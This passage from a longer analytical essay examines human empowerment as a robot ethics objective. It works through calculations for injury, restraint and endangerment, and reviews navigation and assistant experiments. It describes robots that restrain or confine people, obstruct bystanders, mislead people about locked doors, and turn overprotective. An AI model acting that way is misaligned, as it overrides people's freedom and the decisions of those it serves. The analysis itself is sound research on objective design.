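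Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making injured characters' actions less reliable. Each action succeeded with a probability equal to the character's current health divided by its maximum health, and otherwise had the same result as doing nothing. With this change, the companion protected the player from injury as well as death, even with a short lookahead.

The same rule gives the loss from a partial injury to one of the example person's hands. At half health, the hand takes the chosen setting half the time and otherwise stays open. The person conveys the most information by choosing only among the seven other settings, so that an open hand always means a failed attempt. The hand then conveys half of $\log_2 7$ bits, or 1.40 bits, which is 1.60 fewer than a healthy hand.

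Guckelsberger and colleagues attribute the fault to the game, since a living being's ability to act does decline with its health. This is a fair defence for injuries such as a sprained wrist or a broken leg, but the designers had to write the link between damage and ability into the game. Damage that weakens nobody within the horizon still does not reduce empowerment, and pain by itself does not reduce it either.

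### Numb hands, spare hands and injured brains

A numb hand is a harder case. Suppose that it moves normally, but the person can neither feel nor see which setting it is in. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can also start from the uncertainty about the person's actions:

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the person's actions after the final reading. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) calls it "the unperceivable actions". If the person chooses evenly among 1,600 combinations of destination and hand settings, $H(A)$ is 10.64 bits. With a numb hand, 3 of those bits are unperceivable and 7.64 remain. With a missing hand, no bits are unperceivable, but the person has only 200 combinations to choose from, so the result is also 7.64 bits.

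If a robot then crushes the numb hand, the score does not fall. This score is wrong, because a numb hand can still hold a door open. A richer human model would help, since the person can see the door even without feeling the hand. If the model includes sight of the hand, numbness does not lower the score in a lit room but lowers it by 3 bits in the dark, and a robot could restore those 3 bits by switching on a lamp.

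Feeling without movement doesn't add to empowerment either. When Salge and colleagues discuss a box that an agent can't push, they remark that the agent might as well lose the ability to sense it. Similarly, a person with a paralysed hand may value feeling someone else hold it, but losing that feeling wouldn't lower their empowerment, because the feeling doesn't depend on anything they do.

A different problem is that empowerment can miss the loss of a redundant body part. Suppose the person has a remote control hanging from their neck, with eight settings that either hand can select, and perceives only their own position and the setting. With 25 reachable positions and 8 settings, the person has 25 × 8 = 200 possible outcomes, whether they have two hands or one. Losing one hand therefore does not reduce their empowerment, but losing the other as well reduces it by 3 bits.

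A second hand adds a little capacity if hands are unreliable. Suppose each hand fails to change the control's setting one time in ten, leaving it as it was. With one attempt by one hand, the capacity of the control is 2.56 bits. With one attempt by each hand, both fail only one time in a hundred, and the capacity is 2.93 bits, so the second hand adds 0.37 bits. It would add much more if the model included jobs that need two hands, such as opening a jar, because losing either hand would then make some outcomes unreachable.

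The measure can miss brain injuries entirely. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell", the body that remains. So someone who can no longer plan or decide but still has full movement and sensation keeps all 10.64 bits. Heitzig and Potham object that channel capacity ignores the limits of human reasoning. For the measure to register the injury, a designer would have to delete every action sequence that the person can no longer plan.

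### Which senses count

In most of these cases, the answer changed when the human model included a different sense. The table gives the cost of the same injuries, in bits, under three models of the example person:

| Injury | Senses position and both hands | Senses position and remote control | Senses position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hand numb | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| One hand lost | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
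| Both hands lost | 6.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| One step instead of three | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Death | 10.64 | 7.64 | 4.64 |

The last column matches the human model in the simulations of *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, where the person sensed only their own position. In this model, losing access to one of the 25 floor cells reduces the person's empowerment by 0.06 bits, so a robot would sacrifice both of the person's hands to keep that cell within reach.

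Salge and Polani reply that the choice of sensors is also a parameter of the measure, though a less obvious one than the horizon, and they suggest including mainly sensors "associated with capabilities worth preserving". A designer who wants the robot to protect hands should therefore include the sense of what the hands are doing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit in its notation. A matrix $C$ selects the parts of the future state $X$ that the agent seeks to control, and the formula counts only $Y = CX$. In the example, leaving the left hand out of $C$ reduces the hand's value from 3 bits to zero.

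This solves the technical problem but brings back much of the judgement that the measure was meant to avoid, because the designer has to decide whether the use of a hand is worth preserving and can't calculate that from the formula.

For animals, Salge and Polani can appeal to evolution. Senses that register nothing relevant tend to disappear, as eyes do in cave fish, so the remaining ones presumably matter. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) imitated this process in simulation. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, they report that when each sensor carried a penalty, some reliably disappeared while others added enough empowerment to outweigh it. But this selects senses by how many bits they add, which isn't the same as how much they matter. If someone could wiggle their toes in 16 distinguishable ways, the toes would add 4 bits, more than the 3 bits from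 a hand with eight settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general result by constructing cases in which capacity grows without limit over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have. An assistant that maximises empowerment prefers this capacity to an interface through which the person could attain every goal.

A designer who models human senses exactly as they are must still choose a level of detail, and that choice can reverse the ranking of injuries. If the hand has eight distinguishable settings, losing it removes 3 bits, more than the 2.32 bits lost to the leg injury. With five settings the losses are equal, and with four the hand is worth only 2 bits, so the robot would sacrifice the hand to save the leg. In 2013, Salge and colleagues called the right resolution an open research question. Maximum detail doesn't solve the problem, because if a person could sense every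 action they had ever taken, all situations would score the same.

So designers still have to make a judgement about harm, but in a form that is easier to inspect. Before a robot meets a person, they can run a list of injuries through the human model and look for zeros, as in the table above. They can't do this with the word "harm". But it is hard to know what to put on the list. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar problem with an approach to AI ethics based on people's freedoms, which requires a list of fundamental capabilities that is hard to compile.

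Omissions are also more dangerous in a human model than in a written rule. "A robot may not injure a human being" covers hands even if its author never thought about them, but a human model protects only what its designer included or what affects something the designer included. Anything else has a value of zero, so a robot that maximises the score will give it up for the smallest gain elsewhere.

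### What the robot must know about a particular body

Even a well-chosen list of senses gives the wrong empowerment values if it describes the wrong body. Salge and colleagues (2014) say that a general motive should still apply when a person loses a leg or goes blind. The empowerment formula does still apply, but the robot needs new values for the probabilities $p(s \mid a,r)$ whenever the body changes.

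A person who has only one hand and uses the remote control would lose 3 bits of empowerment if they lost that hand. A robot with a standard two-handed model would calculate a loss of zero, because the model includes a spare hand. The person who most needs the hand would therefore get no protection for it. The robot has to learn which body parts work, which can substitute for one another, and which devices the person relies on.

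The robot also has to learn how this person moves. If its training data contain few people with a tremor, it may predict the movements of such a person badly. Suppose the hand works perfectly, but the robot expects it to stay open half the time. The robot will then value the hand at 1.40 bits instead of 3, the same value it would give a hand at half health, and will accept more risk to the hand than it should.

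The person's knowledge matters as well as the robot's. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. If it knows where it starts, it has 2 bits of empowerment. If it doesn't, it can't infer from its final position which way it went, and it has 0 bits. If a blow to the head left the example person this disoriented on an endless floor, they would lose all 4.64 bits of position, twice as much as from the leg injury. A robot that calculated the person's empowerment from its own knowledge of where they are standing would miss this loss.

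Even accurate scores cause a problem when a robot compares people. With the right model, a one-handed version of the example person scores 7.64 bits, 3 bits less than the two-handed version, so the one-handed person's death counts as a smaller loss. A robot that could save only one of them, and compared the losses in bits, would let the one-handed person die. Heitzig and Potham point out that the empowerment literature doesn't deal with combining the scores of several people. The robot could instead measure each loss as a share of the person's own score, which makes every death a loss of 100%. Losing a hand would then be a 28% loss for the two-handed person and a 39% loss for the one-handed person. This is closer to what most people would expect, but the reason for dividing by each person's own score is that their lives count equally, which can't be derived from the channel capacity.

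## Restraint as a loss of reachable states

Restraint means blocking, confining or holding a person without damaging the body. A robot can restrain someone by parking in the doorway of an occupied room, locking the door, or gently holding the person by the wrists, and a rule that only forbids injury allows all three. Asimov's inaction clause might forbid some of these, but only if getting stuck in a room counts as coming to harm, which people will dispute. Many legal systems avoid that dispute by treating false imprisonment as a separate wrong that requires no injury.

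Empowerment covers restraint without a separate rule. Suppose a robot shuts the example person in a single floor cell for all three steps. Both hands still work, so 64 of the 1,600 outcomes remain, and the score drops from 10.64 bits to 6, a loss of 4.64 bits. If the person can instead walk freely but wears stiff handcuffs that fix each hand in one setting, only the 25 floor cells remain, and the loss is 6 bits, the same as for losing both hands. If the robot does both, only one outcome remains and the score is zero bits, the same as for death.

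Restraint is also much easier to score than injury. A designer who wants a robot to protect hands has to remember to include them in the human model, but nearly every such model already includes position. Even the model that senses only position, which assigns zero value to both hands, assigns the full 4.64-bit loss to confinement. The calculation requires a floor plan but no knowledge of anatomy. The obstacle is often the robot itself, and the robot knows its own position more accurately than that of anything else in the room.

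The score also falls when the obstruction is too slight to call confinement. If the robot stands in the cell directly in front of the example person, the person can walk around it but can no longer reach the two cells behind it in three steps. That leaves 22 reachable cells and lowers the score by 0.18 bits. The loss is 0.12 bits when the robot is two cells ahead, 0.06 when it is three cells ahead, and zero when it is four cells ahead.

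A robot can also restrain someone through their beliefs, for example by telling them that the door to a room is locked when it isn't. Unlike physical restraint, this lie doesn't reduce the person's empowerment, because channel capacity is calculated as if they might try any sequence of actions, including walking out. An order to stay put doesn't reduce it either, however obedient the person is.

### A beam across the floor

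The laser simulation in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* takes place on a flat, continuous floor. A beam from the right-hand wall stops the person from passing but doesn't affect the robot, whose body can block it. Salge and Polani calculated the person's empowerment for every position the robot might take and drew the results as a map.

The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam near the right-hand wall, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands close to the person and gets in the way. When the robot is far from both the person and the beam, its exact position doesn't affect the person's empowerment, so the map is flat there.

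The example person's floor shows how large these effects could be. A beam across the whole floor, directly in front of the person, cuts off 9 of the 25 cells and leaves 16, or exactly 4 bits of position. A robot that blocks the beam at its source, out of the person's way, restores 0.64 bits. If the person stands one cell further back, the beam cuts off only 4 cells, and blocking it restores 0.25 bits. Blocking it restores 0.06 bits if the person is another cell back, and nothing if they are further away than that.

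Salge and Polani point out the same effect in their simulation, where the robot has a reason to block the laser only when the person is near enough to pass it. The robot looks considerate because it doesn't remove barriers that nobody is approaching. But a person who needs the way cleared in advance, such as someone who can't easily turn a wheelchair around, gets no help until they reach the barrier. A longer horizon would help with this.

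The simulation is only a proof of principle. The robot had an accurate forecast of the room and the beam, and the simulated person could do nothing but move.

### A robot that learned to give way

A crowd is a harder test because everyone in it, including the robot, is trying to get somewhere. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) describes a robot trained to cross a simulated space with five people in it. The robot learned by trial and error to collect reward, part of which was the empowerment of the people around it.

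People can move at any speed in any direction, so the robot can't count their outcomes. It estimates their empowerment with neural networks instead. An occupancy map stands in for each person's senses. This is a grid centred on the person that records which nearby cells contain someone and how fast they are moving. The first network proposes an action $u$ that the person might take when the current maps are $z$, with probability $\omega(u \mid z)$. The second predicts the next maps, $z'$. The third receives the maps from before and after and tries to recover the action, to which it assigns the probability $q(u \mid z', z)$. The estimate is the average of

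$$\ln q(u \mid z', z) - \ln \omega(u \mid z)$$

over many simulated actions. If the action left no trace in the maps, the third network can do no better than the original odds, and the average is at best zero. If the action made a clear difference, the third network can recover it, and the average is high. An imperfect guesser can only lower this average, so with an accurate forecast the estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. Researchers call it a variational lower bound. The calculation looks just one step ahead.

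The robot's total reward at each moment was

$$R = 0.75\,\hat{I} + 0.25\,R_e$$

where $\hat{I}$ is the empowerment estimate and $R_e$ is an ordinary navigation reward. The navigation reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. There is also a smaller penalty, which grows as the gap shrinks, for coming within 20 centimetres of someone.

The robot still had a harm rule, a penalty for hitting people, and empowerment supplemented it. Van der Heiden and colleagues' claim that their approach avoids hard-coded reward signals is true of the robot's social behaviour but not of its collision avoidance. The penalty was necessary because the modelled person senses only an occupancy map of who is nearby and how they are moving, which doesn't record injuries.

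They tested the robot in 500 simulated episodes. The closest rival was SARL, a learned method that models how the robot and the people in a crowd affect one another. They also ran a robot that the simulated people couldn't see, which had to do all the avoiding itself:

| Robot | People's travel time (s) | Robot's travel time (s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Separation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human empowerment | 9.1 | 10.9 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
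| SARL | 10.7 | 10.6 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Invisible to people | 9.1 | 11.5 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

People around the empowerment robot arrived 15% sooner than those around SARL, and the robot's own trip took only 0.3 seconds longer. The comparison with the invisible robot is more telling, because people don't slow down for a robot they can't see. Their trips took 9.1 seconds, which is therefore roughly the undisturbed time, and people around the empowerment robot took the same time.

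The robot's jerk, or how abruptly its acceleration changes, was a third lower than SARL's, though neither robot's reward included jerk. Van der Heiden and colleagues explain the difference by saying that erratic movement lowers the empowerment of the people nearby. This fits the theory, because an unpredictable robot adds noise to the results of people's actions.

In one run, SARL reached its goal after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five people had reached theirs. The empowerment robot stopped to let people pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five had arrived. The comparison slightly favors the empowerment robot because its crowd had 1.3 seconds longer.

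The experiment is much less informative about injury. The collision rates were 0.1% for the empowerment robot and 0.2% for SARL, a difference of half an episode in 500. Every version of the robot had the collision penalty, so the results don't show whether empowerment alone would have kept it from hitting anyone.

Thirty people also tried the robots in an interactive simulator. Each steered a simulated person across the robot's path and then rated the robot's social performance from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot got the highest ratings, and the difference between the robots was statistically significant. However, the ratings measured how social a robot seemed, not how free the participants felt, and the participants had little to fear from a robot on a screen.

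### Measuring freedom in a crowd

Later work used the same estimate to judge robots instead of training them. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of steering a robot, with 500 simulated trials of each. The robot and the people started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. People's empowerment fell as everyone converged on the centre and recovered as they moved apart. It was also lower in larger crowds. A standard discomfort measure stayed at zero for most of the crossing and jumped only when people came very close, so empowerment gave a much earlier signal.

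Two of the four steering methods also differed significantly from all the others on this measure. One of them drove the robot in a straight line at constant speed and reached the goal in only 5% of trials.

Baddam and colleagues ended a trial if there was a collision and averaged empowerment over the time before it. They acknowledge that a method with a low success rate can therefore still get a high score. A robot that knocks people down early, before the crowd closes in, may even score higher than one that makes it across. Scoring the rest of the trial at zero would fix this, but someone would have to decide that a collision deserves a zero, and that decision would be a harm rule.

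The choice of senses is also odd, because a person with nobody nearby has an occupancy map that stays empty whichever way they walk. Under the definition, that person has zero empowerment, although they are the freest person in the simulation. The measured values were instead higher in thinner crowds, so the networks may have been tracking something other than the channel capacity. Baddam and colleagues describe their work as an initial exploration and call for user studies to check whether the measure matches what people perceive.

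Even a perfect estimate of reachable states wouldn't show who gave way to whom. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) measures this as each party's share of the evading. In simulations with 20 people in a 10-metre square, a robot that dodged only imminent collisions did about 3% of the evading, and the people did about 64%. When the robot used the same avoidance method as the people, its share was about 33%. A person who always steps aside for a robot may lose few reachable positions but might reasonably find this unfair.

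Some designers still specify polite behavior by hand. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) adds a reward for stopping when a pedestrian crosses the robot's path and switches off the reward for speed during the crossing, so hurrying never brings more reward than waiting. It penalizes collisions separately, most heavily when the robot had a chance to yield and kept going. When harm is measured as lost empowerment, two collisions with the same effect on the person count as the same loss in bits, regardless of who could have avoided them.

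### When the robot serves someone else

The First Law protects any human being, but a robot that maximises one person's empowerment may restrain somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and the bystander each kept walking to new goals. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment over three steps, and another inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Yang and colleagues counted the layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random:

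| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant obstructed the bystander without being told to, in ways that a rule against injury would allow. In one layout, an assistant that could push but not pull moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it never helped the user.

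Freezing was the most complete restraint in the experiment because it lasted three steps, the full length of the horizon, so a frozen bystander could not influence any state within it. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because it already modeled the bystander as moving at random.

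The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues did this with equal weights in a preliminary test of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, while the user reached significantly fewer goals. The change therefore doesn't guarantee that the bystander is protected, and it requires someone to choose the weights.

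### Ten steps out of a hundred

So far the confinement has lasted as long as the horizon. Suppose now that the robot looks 100 steps ahead, locks the example person in one cell, and lets them out after 10 steps. With 100 free steps, the person could reach 20,201 cells. With the remaining 90 steps they can still reach 16,381. The loss is

$$\log_2 \frac{20{,}201}{16{,}381} = 0.30 \text{ bits}$$

Handcuffs that come off after 10 steps do not reduce the person's empowerment, because the person can still put their hands in any position before the horizon ends.

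| Restraint | 3 steps, throughout | 100 steps, released after 10 | 100 steps, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut in one cell | 4.64 bits | 0.30 bits | 14.30 bits |
| Handcuffs | 6.00 bits | 0 bits | 6.00 bits |
| Both | 10.64 bits | 0.30 bits | 20.30 bits |

On an open floor, the loss of empowerment depends on the share of the horizon that the person spends confined. Confinement for a tenth of the horizon lowers their empowerment by about 0.30 bits, and confinement for half of it by about 2 bits, whether the horizon is 100 steps or a year. In a closed room of 10 by 10 cells, no cell is more than 18 steps from any other, so a robot could hold a person for 82 steps out of 100 without lowering their empowerment at all.

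Small losses of control are easy to outweigh. Suppose a robot needs ten undisturbed steps to install a light switch that will give the person one more bit of control. Shutting the person away while it works takes away 0.30 bits, so the net gain is 0.70 bits. Most people would call this outrageous even if they wanted the switch.

The robot may also never let the person out. Each time it recalculates, it looks 100 steps ahead. Opening the door now lets the person reach 20,201 cells, while opening it one step later lets them reach 19,801, a loss of 0.03 bits. If keeping the person inside for another step is worth slightly more than that, the robot waits, and it faces the same choice at the next step. The person can therefore be confined for life, even though no single calculation includes a loss of more than 0.03 bits.

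These results come from counting only where the person is at the end. The version that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use counts the whole path, so later freedom can't make up for time in a cell. Choosing among five moves gives the person 2.32 bits at each step, so ten steps of confinement remove 23.2 bits. Ten steps in handcuffs remove 60 bits, because the person could have reset both hands at every step. This version registers brief restraint, but it also counts each idle gesture the person might have made along the way as much as where they end up.

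Another option is to keep a short horizon and add up the scores over time, as Yang and colleagues do with their measure. With a three-step horizon and no discount for later steps, a ten-step lock-up lowers the total score by about 40 bits, and a twenty-step one by about 87. Longer confinement therefore counts as worse, as it should, but the robot still cannot foresee anything more than three steps away.

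### Restraint meant to protect

People often restrain each other for good reasons, as when a parent grabs a toddler at the kerb or a nurse raises the rails on a hospital bed. Salge worried that robots could take this too far. In *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), a press release about the proposal, he said that people don't want to be "oppressively protected by robots" in order to minimise any chance of harm.

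Seventy years earlier, Astounding Science Fiction (1947) published a story about that kind of protection in its July issue, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Its robots, called humanoids, have the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They arrive in a small town with a free trial offer and a booklet that shows machines cooking and typing while their owner lies on a beach. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of the story and its sequel, they enforce their directive so thoroughly that they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new.

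Human empowerment gives no reason to object to the booklet, because an owner whose machine types whatever she wants can still produce the same pages as before. But when the humanoids forbid an activity, they remove outcomes that people could otherwise have brought about, and a permanent ban removes them at every time horizon. The motto doesn't count these losses, so it sets no limit on guarding. A robot that maximised empowerment would at least have a reason to hand back the kitchen knives, since people can do more with them than without them.

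A robot guided by human empowerment also has a reason to prefer restraints that people can undo themselves. Yang and colleagues note that someone locked in a room with a key has more empowerment than someone locked in without one. If the example person needs one step to unlock the door, the two remaining steps are enough to reach 13 cells, so the lock removes 0.94 bits instead of 4.64. The same goes for a robot that holds someone's arm but lets go when they signal. This captures a good part of what people mean by consent, the power to withdraw it, but not whether they agreed to the restraint in the first place. A passenger who asks for the safety bar on a roller coaster loses as many bits as one strapped in against their will.

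How protective the robot is depends mostly on the horizon. With a horizon of three steps, restraining the example person reduces their empowerment by 4.64 bits, so the robot wouldn't do it even to save one of their hands, since losing the hand would reduce it by only 3 bits. With 100 steps, restraining them for ten steps reduces it by 0.30 bits, and the robot would do that to save a thumb. Over a long horizon, brief confinement reduces empowerment so little that even a small risk of death could justify it. Salge's objection to oppressive protection therefore partly applies to long horizons, but he and Polani need long horizons for empowerment alone to replace all three laws.

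## Endangerment as a risk to future capacity

Locking someone up for their own safety only makes sense if they are in danger, so a protective robot needs to measure danger. Endangerment means exposing a person to a chance of injury or death, whether or not the harm occurs. Human empowerment covers near misses, unlike a rule that only forbids injury, because the robot scores a situation from its forecast, before anyone gets hurt.

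In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani mention a bullet and a fall into a pit as dangers a robot might stop. The two affect channel capacity very differently, because someone in the path of a bullet is in danger whatever they do, while a pit only threatens someone who walks into it.

### Danger the person can do nothing about

Suppose that a person has $N$ distinct outcomes and that, with probability $p$, something kills or incapacitates them before the horizon ends, regardless of their actions. Information theorists call this an erasure channel, because the message either arrives intact or goes missing, and the receiver can tell which. The mutual information is again the uncertainty about the person's actions, $H(A)$, minus whatever uncertainty remains after the final reading. With probability $1-p$, that reading shows exactly which outcome the person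 chose, and no uncertainty remains. With probability $p$, the reading is blank. A blank is equally likely after every action, so it reveals nothing, and the uncertainty is still $H(A)$. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore $p\,H(A)$, which gives

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - p\,H(A) = (1-p)\,H(A)$$

If the person uses one action sequence for each outcome, all equally often, $H(A)$ reaches its maximum of $\log_2 N$. The empowerment is then

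$$\mathfrak{E} = (1-p)\log_2 N$$

A 10% risk of death lowers the example person's empowerment of 10.64 bits by a tenth, or 1.06 bits, to 9.58 bits. The robot gets the same result if it averages over the states that its action might lead to, since 0.9 × 10.64 plus 0.1 × 0 is 9.58 bits. The reduction is proportional to the risk, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death lowers empowerment by about 0.01 bits. A 10% risk of losing a hand lowers it by 0.3 bits.

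A risk of death lowers empowerment oddly little, though. Suppose the example person wears a motorised suit that malfunctions 10% of the time, carrying them unharmed to a random cell and putting their hands in random settings. This lowers their empowerment by 1.53 bits, nearly one and a half times as much as a 10% risk of death does. The malfunction has the larger effect because its results look just like deliberate ones, so any reading could be the result of a malfunction. Death produces a blank reading, which can't be confused with the others. A robot that scored only these three steps would accept a 10% risk of killing the person to avoid a 10% risk of the malfunction. Adding up the scores over time would correct this, because the person has 10.64 bits again after the malfunction and none after death.

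The erasure formula closes the loophole in "Little Lost Robot", where a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone and then decline to catch it. Once the weight is falling, catching it preserves the person's empowerment and doing nothing reduces that empowerment to zero, so a robot that maximises the score catches the weight. If the robot's grip fails one time in a hundred, dropping the weight already reduces the person's empowerment by 0.11 bits, which gives the robot a reason not to drop it at all.

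Guckelsberger and colleagues tested whether the companion in their dungeon game would protect the player from a bullet. An enemy faced the player, ready to shoot, and the companion stood where it could intervene. The player's empowerment was highest if the companion could shoot the enemy at close range or stepped between them to take the bullet. As long as the companion gave some weight to the player's empowerment, it killed the enemy, regardless of how much weight it gave its own empowerment and even if the enemy posed no threat to it.

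### The edge of the cliff

Suppose the example person can still reach all 25 floor cells and can also step off a ledge beside one of them. The ledge harms only someone who goes over it, but landing at the bottom counts as one more distinguishable outcome. The number of positions therefore rises from 25 to 26, and the capacity for position rises from 4.64 to 4.70 bits. A railing would prevent that outcome, so a robot that maximised this score would have a slight reason to remove the railing. If the model includes the hands and the fall is fatal, the number of outcomes rises from 1,600 to 1,601, which still increases capacity, though by less than a thousandth of a bit.

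In Salge and Polani's version of the cliff, scoring the edge highly does no damage because the same agent decides whether to jump and can foresee the fall. With human empowerment, the robot scores the edge but the person decides whether to jump. The robot could lead someone to the edge because jumping is an extra option there, and that person might jump.

The edge reduces capacity only when the person's movement is noisy. Suppose a person standing there may slip over it, whatever they meant to do. A slip and a jump end in the same place, so finding the person at the bottom no longer shows which action they chose. If the model includes only position, a slip chance of about 0.7% cancels the gain from the extra outcome. At 5%, the capacity is 4.41 bits, below the 4.64 bits behind a railing, and the option of jumping adds nothing. If the model also includes the hands and the fall is fatal, a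 slip chance of about one in 17,000 is enough for the railing to increase capacity.

The robot therefore sensibly prefers spreading grit on an icy ledge to putting up a railing. Grit removes the noise and keeps the option, giving 4.70 bits of empowerment, while a railing removes both. However, forecast errors also count as noise, so a robot that has never seen a mountaineer walk may overestimate how often she slips and steer her away from edges that are safe for her.

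The score falls just as little for other dangers that a person could avoid. Suppose a trapdoor over a deep shaft will open under one of the 25 cells at the third step. The example person then has 24 × 64 safe outcomes and one fatal one, which lowers the score by 0.06 bits. A harmless crate in the same cell would also lower it by about 0.06 bits, but very slightly more than the trapdoor, because the crate removes the fatal outcome too.

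If the person doesn't know which cell has the trapdoor, every destination carries a 4% risk of death, and the erasure formula gives a loss of 0.43 bits. A warning reduces that loss by 0.37 bits, but only if the robot calculates from what the person knows. A robot that calculates from its own knowledge of the trapdoor gets a loss of 0.06 bits with or without the warning, so it has no reason to give one.

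### When the robot would lock someone in

Now suppose that something threatens the example person wherever they go, and that shutting them in a single cell would protect them completely. Let $E$ be their empowerment without the danger and $c$ the cost of confinement. Left free, they have $(1-p)E$ bits, and confined they have $E - c$. The robot confines them if the second number is larger, which happens when

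$$p > \frac{c}{E}$$

With a three-step horizon, confinement for all three steps costs 4.64 of 10.64 bits, so the robot acts only if the risk of death exceeds about 44%. With 100 steps and release after 10, it costs 0.30 of 20.30 bits, and the threshold is about 1.5%. Ten steps of confinement become easier to justify the further the robot looks ahead:

| Horizon | Time in the cell | Cost of confinement | Score without danger | Robot confines above a risk of |
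|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 steps | 4.64 bits | 10.64 bits | 44% |
| 20 steps | 10 steps | 1.93 bits | 15.72 bits | 12% |
| 100 steps | 10 steps | 0.30 bits | 20.30 bits | 1.5% |
| 1,000 steps | 10 steps | 0.03 bits | 26.93 bits | 0.1% |

For some restraints, any accident probability above zero is enough for the robot to use them. Handcuffs that come off after 10 steps do not reduce a person's empowerment over 100 steps, so the robot handcuffs the person if this prevents an accident, however unlikely.

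Salge and Polani call the horizon "the central free parameter" of the calculation, and here changing it alone takes the robot from neglect to overprotection. The three-step robot leaves someone facing a 40% chance of death because a moment in a cell would remove too many options. It also misses any danger four steps away. The thousand-step robot shuts people in over risks they might happily take for fun. A designer could pick a horizon in between, but would then be choosing an acceptable risk of death through a setting that looks like a technical detail. Guckelsberger and colleagues ran into the same difficulty and warned that a longer lookahead could make their companion "overcautious" in general.

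A longer horizon doesn't always make a helper more protective, though. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper to maximise the choice of another agent, the leader. They measured choice by the number or variety of states the leader could reach, which is closely related to empowerment. In a deterministic environment, the variety measure equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and the resulting states, given how the leader actually behaves.

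In one layout, the leader had already learned to fetch an apple from a dead-end corridor and needed no help. Once inside the corridor, the leader had few places to go. When the helper looked only a short way ahead but gave a lot of weight to how much choice the leader would have later, it stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. With a longer lookahead and the same weight, it moved to a distant cell and let the leader pass. A likely reason is that the leader can walk back out of the dead end, but a short lookahead stops before that happens.

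Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Assistance via Empowerment, an existing method based on empowerment itself. The helper left the corridor open with a lookahead of 1 step but blocked it with lookaheads of 3 and 12. The researchers suspect the results were uneven because the method's approximation mixes in the helper's own empowerment. These were deterministic runs on one tiny grid, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. But nothing in the corridor could hurt the leader, and when the helper blocked it to keep the leader from having few options, the leader couldn't reach its only goal.

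### Forecasting what other people will do

Much of the danger to a person comes from other people, so the robot's estimate of $p$ depends on how it expects them to behave. The game companion kept out of the player's line of fire because its forecast treated all the player's actions as equally likely. The player can move in four directions, shoot or stay idle, so a player who acts at random shoots one time in six. If a single shot would kill the companion, standing in the line of fire therefore lowers its expected empowerment by about a sixth.

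Guckelsberger and colleagues dealt with this through an assumption of trust. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the states before and after the player's move, $\mathfrak{E}_C$ the companion's empowerment and $\tau$ a chosen threshold. The forecast leaves out a player's action $a$ if

$$p(s' \mid s, a) > \tau, \quad \mathfrak{E}_C(s) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathfrak{E}_C(s') = 0$$

The companion assumes that the player won't do anything likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. Because the rule compares the states just before and just after the player's move, the companion still predicts enemy shots. This change raised the scores of places within the player's range, so the companion had less reason to avoid them. Guckelsberger and colleagues consider some coordination of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behaviour.

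The same problem arises when a robot protects one person from another. Suppose a cook is chopping onions, and the robot's forecast gives a 17% chance that the cook will stab the example person. With a three-step horizon, this risk is below the 44% threshold, and the robot does not intervene. With a 100-step horizon, the threshold falls to less than a tenth of the risk, and the robot locks the person away from the cook.

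Trust would prevent this, but it would also make the robot overlook a real attacker, because the rule excludes fatal actions without considering evidence about who is likely to commit them. Salge and Polani think real robots would benefit from not having to hedge against malevolent or merely negligent people. But negligence seems a bad thing to leave out. Some drivers hit people by accident because they are looking at their phones, so a robot that walks a child to school shouldn't assume that every car will stop.

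Both teams recommend a better remedy, which is for the robot to learn how people behave. In one simulation, Salge and Polani mapped the robot's empowerment around a person twice, changing only the forecast of that person's next three steps. The more accurate forecast moved the region where the robot risked a shutdown and separated good positions from bad ones more sharply. If the robot knows which way someone will walk, it can safely stay close on the other side. Salge and Polani also suggest that a robot that learns about others on its own will need organised socialisation, somewhat like an animal's, before anyone can be confident that it is safe.

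### Whether a fence empowers anyone

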